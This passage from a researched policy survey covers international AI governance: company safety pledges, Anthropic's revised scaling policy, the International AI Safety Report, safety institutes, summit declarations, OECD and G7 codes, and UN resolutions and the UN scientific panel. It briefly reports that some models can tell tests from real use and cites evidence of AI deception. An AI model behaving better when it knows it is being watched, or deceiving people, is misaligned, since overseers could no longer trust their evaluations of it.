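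Companies had a similar record on an earlier set of promises to the White House. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on their public disclosures, and they averaged a little over half of the available points. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. The low score on model weights may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

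### The retreat from pausing

Companies have since backed away from their most important promise in Seoul, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI developers, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some by making a pause depend on what competitors did.

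The institute is not neutral. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes, it has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. But the companies' own documents support this finding, and Anthropic has explained its decision at length.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the model for many later frameworks. It tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

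- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had been slow to act, so a threshold that was meant to bring in the whole industry would have bound one company.
- Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. A report from the think tank RAND had found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

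The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards. It moves stronger ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and adds a public report on the company's risks every three to six months.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were unhappy with the change at first but came to think that honesty was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment and ignore the new reports, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

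Their argument about honesty is good, but it does not settle whether the change is compatible with the Seoul pledge. The pledge lets a company's approach "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, which Anthropic did. However, the promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for competition, so a company that released a model above its own threshold because a competitor had done so would break the promise as written in 2024.

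Lawmakers have begun to use these frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories with the most advanced models to give a framework to the AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes companies' promises partly enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague, since they can be fined for breaking them.

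### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also asked for a review of what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government called it a "State of the Science" report and named Bengio as its leader. It resembles the UN's climate reports, which give governments with very different policies a common set of facts. Countries and international bodies nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers decide what goes in, and they do not recommend policies.

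An interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit in May 2024. It found that researchers disagreed sharply about loss of control and that the models of the time were too limited to pose much danger of it. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3, after the writers had finished, so Bengio had to add a note about them. Because the field was moving so quickly, the team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025.

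The second full edition, published in February 2026, expressed more concern about misuse and about the reliability of safety tests. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

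The report has probably done more than the declarations to keep governments' attention on catastrophic risk, since it discusses the subject in detail whatever the summit's focus. But it cannot make anyone act on it, and the United States, an important supporter of the first edition, declined to back the second. The UN has since created its own scientific panel.

### The network of safety institutes

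The network that leaders had proposed in Seoul first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China was not a member. The group was nearly the same as in the Seoul Declaration, except that it included Kenya and did not include Germany or Italy. Kenya was the only African member and the only one outside the rich world.

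The institutes wanted to find out whether they would get the same results when they tested the same model. In a first trial, specialists from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. Small differences in how each team set up a test affected the scores. A second exercise compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks.

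This work is slow and technical, but shared thresholds would be of little use without it, because two governments that measure the same model differently may disagree about whether it exceeds them. The network cannot require a company to hand over a model, and its published exercises have not covered biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name four months later. In December 2025 the international network of institutes did the same, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name describes the network's joint exercises quite accurately. It also suited the American government, which wanted to keep working on tests while distancing itself from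 the previous administration's safety agenda.

Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that experts in their dialogue generally agreed that testing needs independent evaluators as well as the government institutes.

### Paris and New Delhi

France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers gave more attention to investment, jobs, the environment and access to AI than those of the earlier summits had. About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission supported the final statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China, which had not signed the Seoul texts, signed this one.

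The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement praises the earlier summits and notes the commitments companies made there, but the only specific risk it promises to keep addressing is the risk to information integrity.

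India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was the first in the global South. The summit's declaration opens with a principle that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Its seven themes, called chakras, include skills, wider access to AI, its use in science and "secure and trusted AI". CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary.

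Press reports give different totals for the signatories of the New Delhi Declaration, mainly because the list kept growing. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports 88 on 21 February, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia among the signatories.

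| Text | Who agreed | China | United States | Gravest danger it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm, through misuse or problems of control |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | None in particular |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
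| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | Damage to the integrity of information |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | None comparable to Bletchley or Seoul |

The number of countries listed roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the warnings about extreme danger became more specific in Seoul and then disappeared from the main texts. The hosts' priorities partly explain these changes: Britain was particularly interested in frontier risk, France wanted investment, and India wanted AI to serve development. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 also mattered. The US representative in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether, but it could still sign the declaration because the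 text committed it to so little.

The companies' promises also changed in New Delhi, where frontier developers and several Indian companies adopted the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (covered in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). They agreed to share evidence on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These commitments are useful, particularly for countries whose languages chatbots handle badly, but they do not address how to stop a dangerous model. They also set no new deadline for the companies that had never published the framework they promised in Seoul.

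Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

### The G7 code and its reports

The Group of Seven (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) began its own process in May 2023, when Japan hosted the group's leaders in Hiroshima. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, it published a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

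The G7 code lists 11 actions for developers. They should test for risks before and after release, watch for misuse, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, protect model weights, help users recognise AI-generated content, and respect personal data and intellectual property. The code's list of dangers is longer than Bletchley's and includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code says organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose unacceptable risks to safety, security and human rights, but the G7 did not ask companies to set thresholds or promise a pause.

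Few people outside the field noticed the code at first, and nobody could tell who was following it. The OECD, which the G7 asked to help, launched a reporting system in February 2025 to deal with that. An organisation fills in a public questionnaire with seven parts:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its advanced systems
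- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
- how its work benefits people and the wider world.

The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. About 20 organisations had taken part by September 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a South Korean school. Meta and xAI had not. The OECD reviewed these first reports and found that large technology companies tended to have more elaborate methods than the other participants, and that tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside a few big firms.

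A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare than separate policies do, and companies are meant to update their reports every year, so a reader could notice if a practice disappeared. But the questions are open-ended, so a company can describe its red-teaming in general terms without saying which tests its model failed. It can also leave the scheme at any time. The Seoul frameworks are more informative about catastrophic risk, because in them a company must at least state what level of risk it would not accept.

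Seven rich democracies and the EU wrote the code, but other governments have since supported it. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for countries outside the G7 that support the process, with 49 countries and regions as initial members.

### The OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's AI principles, adopted in May 2019, are the oldest of these voluntary texts. Five of them call for trustworthy AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent, is robust and safe, and has someone accountable for it. The other five recommend government policies, such as funding research and preparing workers for change. As an OECD recommendation, the principles have no legal force, but members are expected to do their best to follow them.

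The OECD principles have mainly influenced texts written by other bodies. The G20, which includes China, took its own AI principles from them in 2019. The EU and the Council of Europe both used definitions of an AI system very close to the OECD's. If each law defined AI differently, companies would face repeated disputes over what counted as AI.

Ministers updated the OECD principles on 3 May 2024 in response to generative AI. The new version refers to misinformation, environmental harm and the need for different countries' rules to work together. It also says that people should be able to override, repair or safely switch off an AI system that threatens undue harm or behaves in unwanted ways. This provision is a modest answer to loss of control. It applies to all AI, not only frontier models, but sets no test of whether a developer can switch a system off and no deadline for checking. The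 revised principles had 47 adherents, including the EU and non-members of the OECD such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

Canada and France promoted the Global Partnership on AI, a separate body, as a link between research and policy. It started in June 2020 with 15 members and had 29 by 2024. Its working groups produced studies on subjects such as data, jobs and responsible AI. Its work overlapped a good deal with that of the OECD, which already hosted its secretariat.

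In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI merged their work on AI under the partnership's name. The combined body consists of the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, and all 44 countries take part on an equal footing. This gave India, Brazil and Senegal a say in the OECD's work on AI without joining the OECD. Other countries can apply if they accept the OECD's AI principles, which were largely complete before they arrived.

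## The United Nations: resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and the scientific panel

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, so they can take part in its work on AI without first having to apply for entry or accept principles that others wrote. Each has one vote, unless it is two years behind on its dues. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, followed by the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology. In 2025 it set up a scientific panel and an annual conference, and both began work in 2026.

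### How the Assembly makes a resolution

A resolution usually goes through four steps:

1. A government writes a draft, alone or with allies. If the Assembly has already decided that it wants a text, its president may instead appoint two diplomats as "co-facilitators" to write one.
2. Diplomats go through the draft paragraph by paragraph in informal meetings, and the authors revise it.
3. The authors submit a final draft with a list of sponsors, and other countries can add their names.
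4. If nobody asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts the text by consensus. Any member can request a recorded vote, in which a majority of those voting for or against is normally enough.

The second step takes longest. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* gives a timetable for the 2025 resolution on the panel and the conference, starting with a consultation on 17 January. The first full draft came out on 19 March, and diplomats had read through it five times by 12 May. Four revised versions followed before the Assembly adopted the text on 26 August.

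The UN adopted its first AI resolution by consensus, which means only that no member insisted on a vote. *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024), an Associated Press story published by PBS, goes too far in taking this to mean that all 193 members supported it. A government can let a text pass and then announce that it rejects part of it, as the United States did in 2025 with a resolution on AI in Central Asia. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the US dissociated itself from a paragraph on the UN's development goals and declined to help pay for an AI centre in Tajikistan.

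Assembly resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations to governments, which can ignore them without breaking the law. Companies have no duties under them either. But the Assembly has authority over the UN itself. It can create a body, appoint its members, commission reports from the Secretary-General and decide the budget. This authority is the basis for both the panel and the conference.

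### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the first resolution, 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). China led the second, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

| | 78/265 | 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, by consensus | 1 July 2024, by consensus |
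| Led by | United States | China |
| Sponsors listed on the draft | 55 | 28 |
| Co-sponsors by adoption | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Main subject | Safe and trustworthy AI that helps development | Skills, technology and money for developing countries |
| Risks listed | Discrimination, false information, loss of privacy, wider inequality, accidents, malicious use | "Potential risks and challenges" in general, and biased algorithms |
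| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Both governments consulted widely. The American representative told the Assembly that her country had worked on the text with more than 120 others, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China held four rounds of consultations, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily, *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). But the original lists of sponsors show whom each government approached first, or at least who agreed first. The American draft's sponsors included most of the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. China's draft, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, listed Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan among its sponsors, but no G7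 country. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both lists.

The American resolution focuses more on safety. The Assembly encourages governments to promote testing of AI systems before use, ways for users and outsiders to report flaws and misuse, labels for AI-generated content, and human oversight. It also calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. This is the firmest sentence in either resolution, but each government decides which systems fall under it.

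The American resolution's list of risks includes neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The nearest phrase is "compound threats from malicious actors". Yet only four months earlier, the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. According to the UN's summary, the American representative mentioned "existential challenges" when she introduced the resolution, but the text treats AI's risks mainly as obstacles to development.

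China's resolution is narrower. In it, the Assembly encourages richer countries to offer poorer ones training courses, joint laboratories, technical help and technology transfer. It sets no amounts, and technology is transferred only "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier can refuse. The text has almost nothing on testing AI systems. The only definite task it assigns is a report by the Secretary-General on developing countries' difficulties, due during the session that began in September 2025.

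One sentence in China's resolution, calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, was useful to Beijing in its dispute with Washington. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters on the day of adoption that American actions did not foster such an environment. He was criticizing a proposed US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips. The United States had co-sponsored the resolution anyway, which carried little risk because the sentence names no country and covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. Washington could therefore still defend restrictions as security measures.

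The two resolutions were complementary, as Fu said. ABC News treated them as evidence that the rivals were cooperating. The two governments did cooperate, but neither had to change a policy to support the other's resolution.

Both resolutions exclude military AI. The American one defines the systems it covers as those "in the non-military domain", while the Chinese one includes a separate statement that it does not cover military development or use. Neither covers a program that selects targets for an army, but the Assembly has voted on such systems in other resolutions.

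### The Advisory Body's diagnosis

While governments negotiated these texts, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also had a group of outside experts at work, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which he convened in October 2023 for 12 months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but served as individuals.

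The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report in December 2023 and then collected opinions on it. It held 18 detailed sessions on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and briefed governments and other groups at more than 40 meetings. It also surveyed experts twice, once on AI's risks and once on its opportunities. The final report of September 2024 represents a majority view, and members did not have to agree with every point.

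The Advisory Body found three gaps in the way the world governed AI:

- Representation: many countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in any of the main agreements outside the UN.
- Coordination: separate initiatives could produce incompatible rules. The UN had a similar problem internally, because many of its agencies dealt with some part of AI and none dealt with all of it.
- Implementation: governments and companies made promises without any reliable way of turning them into results.

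Technical standards were a good example of poor coordination. Four large international bodies had 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018. But they had not agreed on definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency", so two companies could both certify a product as fair and mean different things.

The Advisory Body was fairly modest about what the UN could give poorer countries. It noted that none of the world's 100 leading high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, but admitted that this was a rough measure because most of those clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. It thought it unrealistic to promise everyone computing power that even rich countries struggled to get. It aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that researchers in any country could at least adapt existing models and test them on local problems.

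It made seven recommendations, and left the creation of a more powerful international AI agency as a question for later.

### What the Global Digital Compact kept

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The Compact is an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. AI is the last of its five objectives, which also cover subjects such as internet access and online safety. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the AI objective. The table compares the Advisory Body's seven recommendations with what governments agreed.

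| The Advisory Body wanted | Governments agreed to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An international scientific panel | Create one, with balanced geographic representation | Kept |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | Start one alongside existing UN meetings | Kept |
| A standards exchange, with a register of definitions | Call on standards organisations to work together | No new body |
| A capacity development network with shared trainers, computing power and data | Encourage partnerships and use existing UN programmes | No new network |
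| A global fund for AI | Ask the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" | Softened |
| A global framework for AI training data | Ask a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance in general | Softened |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Ask for a proposal for an office covering all digital technology | Softened |

Governments readily accepted the two proposals for study and discussion but were more cautious about money. The Compact instructs the Secretary-General to take the proposed fund "into account", but only when suggesting options for voluntary contributions. His report on those options followed, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*. The options alone provided no computing power, and the countries that most needed the fund could not oblige anyone to contribute.

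The UN set up the office as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but the Advisory Body had wanted an AI office mainly to support the panel, the dialogue and the other new bodies. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments were unwilling to give this office sole charge of the panel's support staff. They turned instead to a working group of many UN agencies. He says UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. The arrangement prevents one agency from controlling the panel's work, but it preserves some of the fragmentation the Advisory Body had complained about.

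### Resolution 79/325

The Compact established only that there would be a panel and a dialogue. Talks led by Costa Rica and Spain settled the details eleven months later in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The main argument was about what the dialogue should eventually produce. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* traces how the answer became weaker with each version:

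- The draft of June 2025 looked forward to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance.
- The draft of July replaced this with a "declaration reflecting common understandings", which governments would negotiate.
- In the final text, the co-chairs of the second dialogue will consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas".

A review of the Compact will then draw on these common understandings. The final version does not specify what form they should take or what happens if governments can't agree on any.

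The June draft also explicitly limited the panel's scope to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final resolution kept this limit, so the panel's mandate does not cover assessing autonomous weapons.

The panel has 40 members who serve for three years. It must publish one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can show governments the evidence without telling them what to do. It can publish shorter briefs on particular themes as well. The Advisory Body had also wanted quarterly research digests and special reports on new risks or serious gaps in governance.

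The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes safe AI, capacity-building, human rights, open-source models and compatible rules. It omits the Advisory Body's proposal that governments voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that their own agencies had struggled to handle. Sharing this information could have been one of the dialogue's more practical uses, especially for countries without an AI safety institute.

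Neither body received a new budget. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources", and travel support for people from developing countries depends on voluntary donations.

In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) still saw considerable value in the agreement, calling the resolution a "timely and substantive step" at a time when consensus was hard to find. That description is reasonable for the panel, which had a clear job and a yearly deadline, but harder to apply to the dialogue, because negotiators had removed its most substantive planned outcome.

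### Choosing the panel

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 places. According to the UN, its new digital office reviewed the candidates with two UN agencies, UNESCO and the ITU, which handles telecommunications. Guterres proposed a list on 4 February 2026. Under the resolution, he had to consider expertise, region, gender and countries' levels of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer.

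IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists two people each from China, Germany and the United States. Other members came from countries as different as Burkina Faso, Latvia, Pakistan and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, became co-chairs.

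The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025, but the United States asked for a vote on appointing the panel's members. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Another 72 members did not vote, so the result was less overwhelming than it first appears, though still very one-sided.

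According to the UN's meeting record, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the organisation should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection to regulation does not apply very well to the panel, which the resolution forbids even to recommend policies. It applies a little better to the dialogue, which governments could one day use to negotiate rules.

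Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a country could not vote against just one candidate.

### Regional balance and scientific independence

The panel needs governments to take its reports seriously and scientists to believe them. Oweke argues that these aims are in tension. Governments are more likely to trust a body that includes their region and answers their questions, but if they have too much influence, the science loses credibility.

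The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, deals with this problem by giving governments and scientists separate jobs. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. This gives governments a stake in the result, but a full cycle takes six or seven years, and disputes over approval have become more common.

The AI panel needed to publish faster than the IPCC, so it reports every year and governments do not approve its text. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any such link and largely won. The panel is therefore freer than the IPCC to publish findings that a government dislikes, but a government can easily disown a report it never approved.

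Regional balance does not in itself make the science worse. With 65 candidates for every place, the Secretary-General could choose a varied panel without appointing unqualified people, and researchers from poorer countries know things that frontier developers would miss, such as how badly a model performs in a local language. But the limit of two members per nationality means that the panel, which must judge the most advanced systems, has relatively few people from the countries where companies build them. American and Chinese institutions produce most of the world's notable models, yet Americans and Chinese hold just four of the 40 seats.

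Independence from companies may be the harder problem. Almost all governments agreed that the panel should be free of industry influence, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of some of its best knowledge of frontier models. In September 2026, a Byline Times investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties matter because the panel depends mainly on trust, though they do not prove that anyone changed a finding.

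The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and afterwards. It does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it has no rules for handling members' conflicts of interest or settling disagreements among the experts. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text for political convenience. At the appointment vote, the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. This is sensible advice, because readers who can see how the panel reached a conclusion have less need to trust each of its 40 members.

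### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months' work. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
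- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- how to manage AI and make it reliable.

The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that governments need scientific evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. A country that waited for a confirmed case of AI helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, would have its evidence only after the weapon existed.

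Bengio was more direct about catastrophe in the press release. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he referred to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His warning covers both loss of control and misuse, and goes much further than the Assembly's resolution of March 2024, which lists malicious use among its risks but not catastrophic harm or loss of control.

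Bengio's statement that science cannot rule out a disaster does not mean that one is likely, and he gave no probability. He was speaking as co-chair, and the panel's 39 other members did not have to endorse his wording. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, so similar warnings from the two projects are not fully independent. The panel's own warning about safeguards carries more weight as a collective judgement, because its members come from every UN region and from both sides of the US-China rivalry.

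Some critics thought the report was too kind to the people who build AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the report's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU and finds that it obscures the role of designers and developers more than they do. He expects this omission to carry over into policy because governments use UN definitions as a reference. He acknowledges that the report elsewhere traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so the panel did not deny human responsibility. But lawmakers often copy a definition without the discussion around it, and those who use this one might have to specify separately who is answerable for a system.

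The panel issued one of its shorter briefs in September 2026. Its next full report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

### The first Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's annual AI for Good summit. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The organisers had invited governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to suggest topics, and promised on the event's official website, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, that "every country has a seat at the table of AI".

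Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports on the speeches. Guterres wanted a global mechanism to make sure AI benefits everyone, and said any future agreement should put safety first, particularly children's safety. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly president, spoke about sexual deepfakes, which overwhelmingly target women and girls. Other speakers wanted governments to move from abstract ethics to practical measures.

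According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that countries in the global South generally lack the ability to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and set standards for them, and that the spread of AI agents was widening the gap. He saw open-source models as one answer, because countries can adapt them to local needs. He also praised China's capacity-building work at the UN. Whatever one thinks of that work, his point about evaluation holds, because a government that can't test a model has to rely on the developer or another government to tell it whether the model is safe.

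The Dialogue gave the panel an audience for its report and put officials from small countries in the same room as AI companies. It was not going to produce an agreement, because resolution 79/325 provides only for a summary by the co-chairs. Xinhua's article describes what speakers wanted and mentions no agreed text, funding or deadline, although its headline, which says that the conference "calls for" a new governance system, could suggest that governments had adopted a joint position.

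Time was also short. If every UN member had spoken during 12 hours of plenary over the two days, each would have had less than four minutes, and companies, scientists and others would have had none. Countries can put their concerns on record at such a meeting, but they can hardly negotiate.

### Consensus and weak texts

Critics of the UN have plenty of evidence that consensus produces weak texts. The 2024 resolutions list general hopes that almost any government could accept. During the 2025 talks, a planned resolution on AI governance was reduced to undefined common understandings. According to the UN's summary, even the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, said after the adoption that it had shown "considerable flexibility", and insisted that this should not be taken as giving up on capacity-building or a meaningful role.

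Defenders reply that a stronger agreement among fewer states would leave out most of the world. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in Geneva that AI was too consequential for a few to shape. The Advisory Body had argued more practically that AI services cross borders easily, so a company could move to wherever the rules were loosest, and an accident in one country could affect many others. On this view, a rule that only some countries accept may fail even in those countries.

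The defenders are right that no other forum includes every state from the start. The UN's work on AI has also given small countries a role in leading it, as well as a vote. Costa Rica helped lead the drafting of resolution 79/325, and El Salvador helped run the first Dialogue, though neither country develops leading AI models. The panel's reports are useful to governments without their own AI experts. The UN published the executive summary in all six of its official languages, but the full report only in English and French.

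The critics are still right about the texts, but consensus only partly explains their weakness. The Assembly can act by majority vote, and it appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2 over the objection of the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry. It could have passed a stronger resolution on AI governance in the same way, but that would still have been a non-binding recommendation, which the United States could have ignored. Consensus can add political commitment from the governments that matter most for the result. It added little here, since the United States let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025 but voted against the panel's members less than six months later.

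Governments have one more chance to get a firmer result from the process. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to seek common understandings among governments in time for a high-level review of the Compact, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

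## Military AI, nuclear weapons and talks between the United States and China

The General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 exclude military AI, and European law has similar exemptions. Governments dealt with military AI in other forums. The United States collected endorsements for a declaration on responsible use, and a series of summits produced similar texts. Diplomats argued over a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the United States and China discussed nuclear weapons.

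Military AI includes much more than weapons. An army might use it to predict when a helicopter needs repairs, translate intercepted messages or rank buildings as possible targets. The narrower term "autonomous weapon" refers to a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Endorsers accept that military AI must comply with international law and remain within a "responsible human chain of command and control". They also agree to ten measures, which include:

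- reviewing whether new AI capabilities are lawful
- having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, such as weapons
- training personnel not to trust a system's output blindly
- testing systems throughout their working lives
- being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

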